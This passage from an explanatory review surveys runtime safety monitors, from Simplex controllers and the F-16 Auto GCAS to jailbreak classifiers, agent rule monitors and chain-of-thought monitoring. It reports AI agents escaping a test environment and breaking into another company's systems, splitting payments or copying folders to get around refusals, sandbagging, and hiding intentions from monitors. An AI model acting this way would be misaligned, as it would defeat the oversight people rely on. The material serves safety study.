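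*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) takes the first approach, using a mathematical proof of safety, called a barrier certificate, to derive switching conditions that take little computing to check. In tests on a realistic simulation of a microgrid, a small electricity network, the monitor switched only a short time before a violation would have become unavoidable. It kept the grid safe even when attackers manipulated the neural controller's inputs.

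Recent proposals apply the architecture to systems that include foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) keeps the classical switch and recommends real-time reachability analysis. This analysis calculates all the states the machine could reach, rather than a single predicted path, and must finish within the time available for each decision. The paper also stresses that the fallback controller need not do everything the main one does. For example, a vehicle that uses a foundation model to follow spoken directions could use a fallback controller that only stops the vehicle.

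### Fallback controllers that nobody has verified

Some machines have no verified fallback controller, because the best available methods for keeping them safe are themselves too complex to verify. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, deal with this by checking the fallback controller's plans instead of the controller. Each step has four parts:

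1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The fallback controller proposes a whole sequence of commands that starts with the main controller's command and ends somewhere safe.
3. The monitor simulates the sequence. If the system would remain safe indefinitely, the monitor stores the sequence in place of the old one.
4. The machine carries out the next command in the stored sequence.

If the new plan is unsafe or takes too long to check, the machine continues with the last plan that passed. Mehmood and colleagues proved that the machine stays safe whatever the two controllers do, provided it starts with a safe plan and the monitor accepts only safe ones. The proof still depends on the monitor having an accurate model.

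A test of Black-Box Simplex used simulated F-16 fighters that flew towards each other across a circle. The fallback controller used neural networks intended for encounters between two aircraft. With three aircraft and no check on the networks, two of the aircraft came within 175 feet of each other. Black-Box Simplex kept them at least 1,602 feet apart, above the required 1,500. With four aircraft, the unchecked networks kept the aircraft safe but sent them on wide detours that left at least 5,342 feet between them. Black-Box Simplex let them pass at 1,600 feet and so stay closer to their intended routes.

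With fifteen aircraft, the smallest distance was 1,500.5 feet, which left a margin of six inches. That is enough in a simulation where the monitor's model is exact, but a gust of wind would eliminate it. The monitor can allow for disturbances by checking a range of possible paths, which took about two milliseconds in a separate test with seven ground robots. The aircraft are harder to simulate. A laptop ran the model about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so it would run at less than four times real time for fifteen on the same processor. With a decision every two seconds, the monitor could simulate only about seven seconds ahead, while crossing the circle takes nearly two minutes.

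### Changing the command as little as possible

Switching controllers can be abrupt. A car that either drives normally or brakes at full force will be unpleasant to ride in, and repeated switching can wear out its parts. Hobbs and colleagues describe a gentler alternative, *active set invariance filtering*, which sends the machine the safe command closest to the main controller's command.

To apply this to the car, define its margin as the gap minus the distance it needs for braking, leaving out the 0.5-second delay for simplicity:

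margin = gap − speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

The filter limits how fast the margin may shrink. The smaller the margin, the more slowly it may shrink, and at zero it may not shrink at all. If the margin may shrink each second by no more than its current size, the rule becomes:

acceleration ≤ braking × (margin ÷ speed − 1)

Suppose the car is moving at 20 metres per second on a dry road and the main controller wants to accelerate at 2 m/s². The table compares what the filter and a simple switch would do at different distances. Negative numbers mean braking.

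| Gap | Margin | Most acceleration the filter allows | Command with the filter | Command with a switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 40 m | 5 m/s² | 2 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| 60 m | 20 m | 0 m/s² | 0 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² | −2.5 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

The filter intervenes earlier but less forcefully. Designers can adjust how early by changing how fast the margin may shrink. The filter still needs a correct figure for the brakes. It may also need a fallback controller, because something unexpected can push the machine into a state where no command satisfies the rule.

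The safe command closest to the main controller's isn't always the best one for the task. If the main controller steers straight at a tree, the smallest safe correction might take the car past the tree on the side away from the destination.

### Collision avoidance on fighter aircraft

The United States Air Force has used this kind of monitor since 2014. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control of a fighter aircraft that is about to hit the ground. The main controller is usually the pilot. Weber (2024) reports in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* that flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

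The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. It takes over when this path comes within a safety buffer of the ground. On the F-16, the recovery is always the same: roll until the wings are level, then pull up at five times the force of gravity. A fixed manoeuvre is easier to verify than one calculated for each emergency, and pilots trust it partly because it resembles what they learn in training.

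In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, so a cautious monitor would constantly interrupt them. One pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Its designers needed to know how late it could act. In a 1995 study, pilots flew at the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. From the results, the designers decided that an intervention would not count as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at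 which a recovery would just clear the ground. By then, a pilot aware of the danger would already have acted.

Auto GCAS's designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system doesn't activate during landing or aerial refuelling, and the pilot can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off. Auto GCAS is therefore not a strict restraining bolt, because the pilot it monitors can override it. That is reasonable for a pilot who doesn't want to crash, but a learned controller that could turn off its monitor might do so whenever the monitor interfered with its task.

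The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The manufacturer's page, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, perhaps only because one page is older than the other. Either count is good evidence that a late, simple intervention works in practice, but neither shows how often the system intervened needlessly or failed to act. The laboratory also claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from ground collisions.

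A single recovery manoeuvre is not enough when dangers coincide. An aircraft near the ground may be about to collide with another aircraft, and diving to avoid the collision would be fatal. The Air Force's planned successor combines protection against both dangers and rules out any evasive manoeuvre that would hit the ground. Hobbs and colleagues also describe a modular design that keeps the monitors separate and deals with the most critical danger first. This design is easier to verify, but avoiding a mountain might take the aircraft into a no-fly zone.

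### When should control return?

In the original Simplex architecture, a main controller that had proposed an unrecoverable action stayed off until someone turned it back on. Auto GCAS returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain. Immediate return suits a brief emergency, but it can make the two controllers alternate rapidly if the main one keeps heading for the same obstacle. Alternating between two controllers can also make a machine unstable, even if each is stable on its own. For this reason, *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) sets out design considerations for stability as well as safety.

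Phan and colleagues set a stricter condition for returning control to the main controller than for letting it keep control. In their simulation, a small rover must reach a target without hitting obstacles. At full speed, the fallback controller takes over if the rover's next step would bring it within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. The main controller regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. A rover that only stopped might never meet this condition, so the fallback controller also turns it in a safe direction and drives it clear. For other machines, the monitor simulates the main controller for several steps and returns control only if it wouldn't have to intervene again during that time.

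The main controller may make the same mistake again, so Phan and colleagues' *Neural Simplex Architecture* retrains it while the fallback controller is in charge. At each step, the main controller proposes an action, and the system simulates the effect instead of carrying the action out. If the machine couldn't have recovered from the action, the main controller receives a large penalty. The safety argument doesn't depend on the main controller, so retraining doesn't weaken it.

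The fallback controller took over in 456 of 10,000 rover trips, which gave about 71,000 rounds of retraining. Phan and colleagues tested the main controller by itself on 1,000 trips before and after retraining. The number of trips on which it reached the target rose from 865 to 970, and the number on which it proposed an unrecoverable action fell from 100 to 8. Three million further steps of ordinary training helped less, presumably because the retraining concentrated on situations the rover had trouble with. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so the improvement may be smaller where the obstacles are arranged differently.

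They also found that penalties mattered in the initial training. In a simulation of balancing a pole, controllers that learned only from corrected actions proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 tests, while controllers penalised for their unsafe proposals never did. But Alshiekh and colleagues had found that penalties could lead a shielded agent to settle on worse paths, so whether to use them seems to depend on the task.

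Whether control should return automatically depends on why the monitor intervened. If a pilot fainted and has woken up, or a controller made one bad choice in an unusual situation, there is little reason to wait. If a sensor has failed, the conditions for returning control may appear to be met only because the monitor is reading false data, so a person should find the fault before control returns.

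### Tasks with no safe state

The architecture works well for vehicles because most of them have a safe state they can reach. A car can stop at the side of the road and a drone can land. An aeroplane can circle while people work out what to do, until it runs low on fuel. A spacecraft can stay in a safe orbit without using any fuel. These states are easy to describe, and reaching them is usually much simpler than the vehicle's normal task.

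Even for vehicles, a safe state depends on the circumstances. Stopping is dangerous on a railway crossing, and pulling over can injure someone trapped under the car.

Medical systems have fewer safe states. Phan and colleagues also tested their design on a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin can lower blood glucose to a dangerous level. No controller can remove insulin from the body, and the fallback controller can only turn off the pump, so the monitor has to act before the patient has received too much. Before retraining, the main controller proposed an unrecoverable dose in all 1,000 tests; after retraining, it did so in none. But the guarantee covered only low blood glucose. A patient whose pump stays off will eventually have too much glucose, so turning it off is only a temporary solution.

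Other tasks have no simple fallback that is safe even for a few seconds. A party robot carrying wine can always take it back to the bar. But when it is helping an elderly guest down the stairs, the guest may fall if it lets go, or lose balance against its arm if it freezes. A fallback controller that could finish the descent safely would need most of the main controller's abilities and would be about as hard to verify. The host would do better to decide beforehand that the robot may help on the stairs only when someone is there to take the guest's other arm.

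## How do monitors check language models and the agents built on them?

Shields and fallback controllers rely on a short list of possible actions or a model of how the world responds to them, and neither is available for a language model. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so its action can be almost any string of words. An agent built on a language model can also make tool calls, which are requests to other software to send an email, run a program or pay a bill. Nobody has a complete model of what happens after an email is sent, so engineers can't compute a winning region for sending one. The principles are also often written in plain language, taken from a company handbook or a list of forbidden topics.

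Developers mostly train a second model to judge the first, or translate the principles into rules or code that can check a tool call before it takes effect. Many systems do some of both.

### From written principles to a guard model

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built guard models to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its main concern was the universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a field. Someone without scientific training would need many detailed and correct answers to build such a weapon, so a jailbreak that works only once is much less dangerous.

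Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, began with a "constitution", which lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content in plain language. For chemical weapons, the forbidden kinds include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. The permitted kinds include explaining high-school chemistry, and without entries like this the classifiers would refuse too many harmless questions. The constitution becomes a monitor in four steps:

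1. A language model that has no training to refuse harmful requests writes questions covering both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. Further programs translate, paraphrase and disguise the examples, and a model invents new attacks, so that the training data shows the same content in many forms.
4. The researchers add a large pool of ordinary harmless questions and train language models to tell the harmful examples from the harmless ones.

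The researchers can cover a new danger by editing the list and generating new examples. But the classifier learns from the examples, so it can miss a case that the list covers if the examples leave it out.

The 2025 design has two classifiers. The input classifier reads the user's message before the model answers. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it, and after every token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. The stop must be immediate for this to work. During testing, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

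Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody got answers to all ten that were even half as detailed as an unguarded model's. However, the prototype refused far more requests than later versions did. An improved version, which these participants did not attack, raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests, it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone.

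### Judging the question and the answer together

A monitor that reads only a model's answer can miss what the answer means. "Mix them in equal parts" is fine if it refers to oil and vinegar but dangerous if it refers to two cleaning products. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the two classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. This made attacks harder but required about 50% more computation, because a larger model had to read every answer.

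A cascade reduces the computing that monitoring takes. A monitor that needs little computing reads every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a monitor that needs more. The first monitor can be allowed many false alarms because an alarm leads to a closer look rather than a refusal. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 method for finding objects in images, which quickly discarded most of the picture and used most of its computing on the parts that might contain an object.

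The cheapest monitor is a *linear probe*. As a language model reads and writes, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

probability of harm = σ(w · activations + b)

Here *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

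Training the probe is awkward because each label describes a whole conversation, while the probe has to score every token. If two conversations open with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout that paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues gave the most weight to the tokens where the probe assigned the highest probability of harm, so it could score the opening as harmless without a penalty. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens, which prevents one odd word from triggering an alarm.

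In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a separate classifier. The verdict on those conversations combines both scores, weighted 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. The combination is more accurate than either monitor alone, probably because the two make different mistakes. Their scores agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers did.

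The table compares four versions. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Refusals on real traffic | Attack attempts | Serious vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
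| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

The newest system clearly needs much less computation than the 2025 design. If the 2025 design added about 24% to the computation needed to run a model, the newest one would add less than 1%. The improvement in refusals is smaller than the published comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, with the 0.38 percentage points reported in 2025, but the older design refused only 0.073% of requests when they measured it themselves. The newest system also refuses slightly more requests than the exchange classifier.

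There is weaker evidence that the newest system is harder to defeat. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to uncover about four serious vulnerabilities, but would uncover one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Expert attackers working outside the reward programme also found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers, though they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

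### One payment, three checks

Stopping an answer halfway usually prevents the harm, because the user never sees the rest, but a tool call may take effect all at once. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives the example of a person who asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. Suppose the party host makes this request, meaning a son called Bob, but the agent picks a new colleague with the same name. The host's principle is that any payment outside the family needs confirmation. Three kinds of monitor would check this payment in different ways.

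AgentSpec is a small language for writing rules. Each rule has a trigger, which is an event, a condition to check, and an enforcement, which is what happens if the condition holds. In this example, the rule is triggered when the agent is about to transfer money. If the recipient is not a family member, the host has to approve the payment. A rule could instead stop the agent, carry out a prepared action or make the language model reconsider. The software intercepts the agent before each action, after each result and when it finishes, so it would pause this transfer and show the host the wrong Bob's details.

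**Reasoning over a policy.** Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, start from a policy document. A language model extracts individual rules from it, writes them in temporal logic, splits up the vague ones and merges duplicates. Software then groups the rules by the actions they concern, so a payment calls up only the rules about payments. The host's principle becomes:

always (transfer ∧ ¬family → confirmed)

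When the agent proposes the payment, the monitor searches the agent's history and uses other tools to find out which labels are true. It finds that the recipient is not family and that the host has not confirmed anything, so the payment would break the rule.

This doesn't settle the matter, because each rule has a weight that the system has learned from examples. The probability of an option is proportional to *e* raised to the total weight of the rules that the option satisfies. If the host's rule has a weight of 2 and no other rule applies, not paying scores e², or about 7.4, and paying scores 1. The probabilities are then 88% and 12%. The monitor allows an action only if:

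probability of acting − probability of not acting ≥ ε

The designers choose the threshold ε, and at zero this payment easily fails the check. Chen and colleagues use weights because some extracted rules are wrong, and treating every rule as absolute could raise too many false alarms. But weights also allow minor rules together to outweigh an important one. If two rules with weights of 1.5 favoured paying the bill today, paying would score higher, and the monitor would approve it without the host's confirmation.

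**Verified code.** Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, have a language model write a short program that makes the decision. The host's program would allow a payment only if the recipient is family or the host has confirmed it. Before anyone uses the program, it goes through three stages:

1. A language model looks for ambiguities and asks the user about them, such as whether an ex-husband counts as family.
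2. It writes test cases and revises the program until the program passes.
3. A program verifier called Nagini tries to prove that the program obeys a contract, which says what must be true before the program runs and what must be true afterwards. If the proof fails, the verifier's error report goes back to the language model for another revision.

The proof covers every possible input, which no set of tests could do, but a language model still has to supply the inputs. When the agent proposes the payment, the model reads the agent's text and identifies the recipient. If it mistakes this Bob for the host's son, the program will approve the payment, because that is the proven behaviour for that input. Miculicich and colleagues also acknowledge that a language model wrote the contract, so the user has to check that it matches what they meant.

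### What the evaluations found

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on RedCode-Exec, a benchmark of 750 instructions that try to get an agent to run risky code. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them (79%). The rate rises to 91% without two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the flaw it had been asked for. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 through as harmless. They had written the rules by hand from descriptions of the same risks, so the results mainly show that AgentSpec can express such rules, and are weaker evidence of how it would handle a danger nobody had described.

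With a simulated household robot, the rules stopped every hazardous task in the benchmark, while the share of safe tasks that the robot completed fell only from 59% to 54%. One rule listed the things the robot may pour water on, such as houseplants, so it could not pour water on a laptop or any other object missing from the list. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules for a coding agent, it sometimes listed particular files to protect instead, which left similar files unprotected.

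The model's other rules also varied in quality. For the household robot, about 96% of the alarms were correct, but the rules missed around 29% of the hazards. One rule banned all pouring, including watering plants. Hand-written rules prevented traffic violations in all eight driving scenarios, while the model's rules prevented them in five. A language model can save a rule's author a lot of typing, but someone who knows the task still has to review the rules.

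Chen and colleagues built a benchmark from 960 instructions for web agents, which do tasks such as shopping online or managing software projects. They recorded safe runs, then produced runs that broke a policy by attacking the agents through their memory or the web pages they visited. The table shows results averaged across the two kinds of attack. All the monitors used the same policy and the same language model, GPT-4o, from 2024.

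| Monitor | Correct verdicts | False alarms | Broken rules identified | Time per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reads the whole policy | 75% | 7% | 32% | 6.5 s |
| GPT-4o checks each rule in turn | 82% | 17% | 72% | 78 s |
| GuardAgent, an earlier monitor | 83% | 13% | 63% | 61 s |
| ShieldAgent | 91% | 5% | 90% | 32 s |

Checking each rule separately finds more violations than reading the policy as a whole, but each extra check adds a risk of false alarms. ShieldAgent avoids much of that risk by checking only the relevant rules.

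ShieldAgent judged about nine in ten recorded runs correctly, but it did less well when it had to improve an agent's behaviour as the agent worked. Chen and colleagues tested this in six web environments by giving the agent ShieldAgent's feedback after each step. Among the tasks it completed, the agent followed the policy in 45% on average without a monitor and 64% with ShieldAgent, so more than a third still broke the policy with the monitor in place.

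The tests of VeriGuard suggest why. They used Agent Security Bench, which attacks agents in several ways, including through instructions hidden in material that the agent reads. With Claude Sonnet 4 and no defence, half the attacks succeeded. VeriGuard stopped all of them, but so did a plain guard model that received the same information and decided whether each action broke the policy. However, the agent completed 85% of its tasks with VeriGuard and 68% with the guard model. Results for Gemini 2.5 Pro were similar, at 67% and 52%.

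When Miculicich and colleagues added VeriGuard's stages one at a time, successful attacks fell to zero before they added the verifier, which weakens the case that formal proof is the source of VeriGuard's protection. The benchmark may be too easy to show what a proof contributes, since a proof matters most for unusual inputs that the tests leave out. On another benchmark, where agents must refuse to do certain web tasks for certain users, VeriGuard caught 99% to 100% of violations, but AGrail, a monitor that learns from experience, gave correct verdicts more often overall.

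### What to do after catching a violation

One test of VeriGuard kept the checks the same and changed only the response to a violation. The agent, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash, completed 62% of its tasks when nobody attacked it.

| Response | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38% |
| Block only the suspicious tool call | 0% | 45% |
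| Name the broken rule and ask for a new plan | 12% | 62% |
| Block the tool call and ask for a new plan | 0% | 63% |

If a monitor only blocks actions, the agent often gets stuck, like the party robot that carries wine to a child and then can't serve it. An agent may also ignore a monitor that only gives advice. When the monitor blocks an action and explains why, the agent stays safe and can find another way to do its job. ShieldAgent's weaker results on live tasks fit this pattern, because in those tasks the monitor gave the agent feedback that it could fail to act on.

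### Why keep goals and norms apart?

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* that responsibility is hard to trace when a developer trains a language model to weigh its task against its principles and trusts its judgement instead of using a separate monitor. They call this the "flattening problem" because a single policy turns goals, norms and the balance between them into one choice of action. If the agent then does something wrong, nobody can tell whether it lacked the right norm or gave that norm too little weight. People affected by the decision have no particular rule to challenge, and testers have to examine the entire policy because they can't isolate the part that handles norms.

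Their alternative, GRACE, has three parts:

- The Moral Module works out which kinds of action are permissible. It uses explicit reasons, such as "the patient has asked for this", and some reasons outrank others.
- The Decision-Making Module contains the original agent. It picks the most useful action of a permissible kind.
- The Guard checks the specific action and blocks it if it doesn't fit.

A person or committee, called the Moral Advisor, reviews the agent's behaviour and corrects it by naming the reason that should have applied.

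Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an AI therapy assistant. A patient writes that they are going to the park and intend to hurt themselves. The Moral Module's two reasons for action are to protect private information and to follow the patient's wishes. It treats the patient's location as private, so the assistant does nothing. The Moral Advisor responds that the assistant should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The module adds this as a reason and ranks it above privacy.

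In a later version of the case, the patient also asks that nobody intervene. The module now has a reason to report the risk and a reason to follow the patient's wish, and neither is ranked above the other. It permits either action, and the original agent chooses. If the agent chooses to report the risk, the Guard checks that the number it is about to call belongs to an emergency service.

This arrangement makes errors easier to trace. If the assistant behaves badly, the record shows whether the Moral Module permitted the wrong kind of action or the agent chose a forbidden one that the Guard failed to stop. But in the hardest version of the case, the opaque model that the design was meant to constrain still makes the decision. The Moral Advisor can add a ranking afterwards, but that may be too late to help the patient.

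A separate monitor also improves accountability only if it gives reasons for its verdicts. A neural guard model can show that it blocked an answer, but not necessarily which principle it applied. In the ShieldAgent tests, GPT-4o usually reached the right verdict when it read the whole policy, but it failed to identify most of the broken rules. An operator explaining those verdicts to a customer would often have had the wrong reason or none. ShieldAgent, which checks explicit rules, did much better.

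Jahn and colleagues have built two early versions of GRACE, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models. They have not yet measured how much GRACE slows an agent down or how reliably it enforces norms, so the case for it is still mainly theoretical.

### What separation costs

A separate monitor adds delay. AgentSpec takes about three milliseconds to evaluate its conditions for a coding agent that spends around 25 seconds on a task, so nobody would notice. Monitors that have to reason are much slower. ShieldAgent takes 32 seconds per sample, which may be acceptable before a large payment but not before every click. A cascade can reduce the delay by sending only doubtful cases to the slow monitor. Asking a person takes longest, and the delay depends on when they see the request.

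A separate monitor may also have too little information to judge an action. If it receives only a request to send $100 to "Bob", it can't determine which Bob the agent has chosen or which one the host meant. It needs the account details, the host's contacts and the original conversation. Exchange classifiers exist for the same reason. Chen and colleagues found that monitors generally did worse against attacks through the agent's memory, which they had no access to, than against attacks through visible web pages.

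A monitor given more context has more to read, gets access to more private information, and sees the same material that may have misled the agent. A linear probe avoids part of this problem because it uses the model's activations, which already reflect the whole conversation. But the probe is less separate from the model it watches. Its weights fit one model's activations, so the developer has to train a new probe for each new model.

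### Watching the whole sequence of actions

Agents increasingly work for long periods without supervision. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company let some of its staff use a model trained for long-running tasks. The model failed in ways that existing tests had not revealed, and OpenAI paused access to it. The company then built new tests from these failures, trained the model further and gave users more visibility and control. It also added trajectory-level monitoring, which judges the agent's sequence of actions as a whole. OpenAI restored limited access after making these changes.

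A model that keeps trying for longer has more opportunities to do something unwanted, as OpenAI points out, and tests designed for shorter tasks may miss how it does so. Checking each action separately can also miss harm, because every step in a harmful sequence can look acceptable. Suppose the host's agent may pay up to $200 without asking. If it splits a supplier's $1,000 bill into five payments of $200, each one passes the check. Similarly, if the monitor stops the agent from opening a private folder, the agent might copy the folder elsewhere, rename the copy and open it. Each command is ordinary on its own, so the monitor has to check the whole sequence to detect that the agent is working around a refusal.

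A formal rule is enough for the split payments. A monitor can keep a running total for each supplier and ask the host before the total passes $200, much as an automaton tracks whether a guest has already had a drink. The private folder is harder because there are too many ways to get around a refusal for anyone to write a label for each. A guard model that reads the whole record is more likely to detect a workaround, but it may do so only after several of the actions have taken effect.

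Long tasks also produce more false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions and its errors are independent, an agent that takes 200 harmless actions has an 87% chance of at least one needless interruption. Judging the whole sequence can reduce these interruptions, because an action that looks odd by itself may make sense given the actions before it. But the monitor still has to check a payment or a deletion before the agent carries it out, and use the longer record to decide whether the agent should continue.

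## What is gained by monitoring a model's reasoning as well as its actions?

Suppose an agent splits a bill into smaller payments to stay under the host's payment limit. A monitor on tool calls needs a rule about running totals to catch this. But many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and this one may have written that smaller payments would avoid having to ask permission. A monitor that reads this reasoning could stop the agent before it pays anything.

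### From reasoning to verdict

Reasoning models are language models trained to write at length before they answer or use a tool. This text is called the chain of thought, or CoT. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, describes how a monitor can use it. The monitor is usually another language model that has been told what to look for. It reads the reasoning along with other relevant information, such as the task and the agent's actions, and flags anything suspicious so that the system can intervene.

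OpenAI uses several layers of monitoring, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Probes look for patterns in the model's activations, reviewer models read its reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents read the full transcript to decide whether a person should step in. OpenAI tested the system on records of a July 2026 incident in which its agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In this test, the monitors raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in.

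OpenAI expanded its monitoring after that incident, so its engineers knew what kind of behaviour the monitors had to catch. A second case is better evidence because it was unplanned. In September, a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error, and the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes. Neither case shows how much the written reasoning contributed, because the monitors also had access to the model's actions.

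### Why a model would write down a bad intention

Developers train reasoning models mainly by rewarding good results. Korbak and colleagues explain that this training doesn't directly reward or punish the reasoning, which changes only to the extent that it helps the model reach a rewarded answer. A model may therefore learn to keep an intention to misbehave out of its answers while still writing about it in its reasoning. Researchers have found models openly stating their reasons, such as "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". The payment record alone wouldn't show that the instruction came from a website and not from the user.

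A model's reasoning is most useful when its action has both an innocent and a guilty explanation. A model that deliberately does badly on a test (*sandbagging*) gives the same wrong answers as one that can't do the task. An action such as wiping a company's backups is easier to judge on its own. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that for many severe kinds of misbehaviour, monitors could detect highly destructive actions without the reasoning.

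In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI compared monitoring a model's reasoning with monitoring its actions. Korbak and colleagues, who include Baker, cite the experiment as evidence that reading the reasoning can catch misbehaviour better than watching actions alone.

### When does a model need to reason in text?

Korbak and colleagues argue that a chain of thought is likely to contain useful evidence, because a model needs to write out its reasoning on hard tasks and tends to do so on easier ones anyway.

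Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Information moves up the stack and can get back to the lower layers only through the tokens that the model writes. If a calculation has too many successive steps for one pass through the stack, the model has to write out intermediate steps. People can normally read these steps because models learn from human writing.

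Monitoring a model's written reasoning helps only if the text reflects the computation behind the model's actions. A model could use ordinary words with private meanings, or write out the harmless parts of a plan and work out the incriminating part internally. Some harmful actions also require little reasoning. An agent would probably need a long plan to copy itself to another company's servers unnoticed, but it could delete a customer database with one command.

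A model's tendency to write out more reasoning than it needs to is a weaker basis for monitoring, because it is only a habit. Korbak and colleagues point out that this habit could weaken if the model is trained to be brief or becomes aware that its reasoning is being monitored. They conclude that when a task doesn't require written reasoning, a harmless-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence that the model is safe.

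### Training against the monitor

If a model loses reward whenever a monitor finds intentions to cheat in its reasoning, it can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it. The monitor reports the same improvement either way. Korbak and colleagues also cite Baker and colleagues' experiment for this danger, warning that training that directly shapes the reasoning may make it a less faithful record of how the model reaches its decisions.

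OpenAI therefore tries not to show a model's reasoning to the automated graders that score its behaviour in training. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the company has followed this rule since its first reasoning model. It even hid that model's chain of thought from users, so that it would not later be under pressure to make the text look acceptable.

The rule is hard to follow perfectly. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded the reasoning in some training runs, and investigated whether this had made the models harder to monitor. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with OpenAI's fairly reassuring analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Training can also affect the reasoning indirectly. The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to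 give answers that look good may change how it reasons. And if developers use a monitor to find and fix the tasks on which models cheat openly, the cheating that remains may be the kind the monitor misses.

Korbak and colleagues think developers might reasonably train a model's reasoning if doing so made the model much better behaved and only slightly harder to monitor, so they don't propose an absolute ban on such training.

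### How to measure monitorability

*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) defines monitorability as how well a monitor can predict some property of a model's behaviour from its reasoning. The reasoning has to contain the relevant information, and the monitor has to understand it, but the reasoning needn't include every step. For example, a model doing long multiplication may leave out that 2 × 2 = 4, and a monitor that knows this can still follow the calculation.

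OpenAI's tests have the model perform a task and then ask a monitor a question about what it did. There are three kinds:

- In an *intervention* test, researchers change something, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether this influenced the answer.
- In a *process* test, the task has only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps that the model took.
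- In an *outcome-property* test, researchers can check a fact about the result independently, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task, and the monitor has to predict it.

The score, called g-mean², combines misses and false alarms:

g-mean² = share of true cases that the monitor flags × share of other cases that it clears

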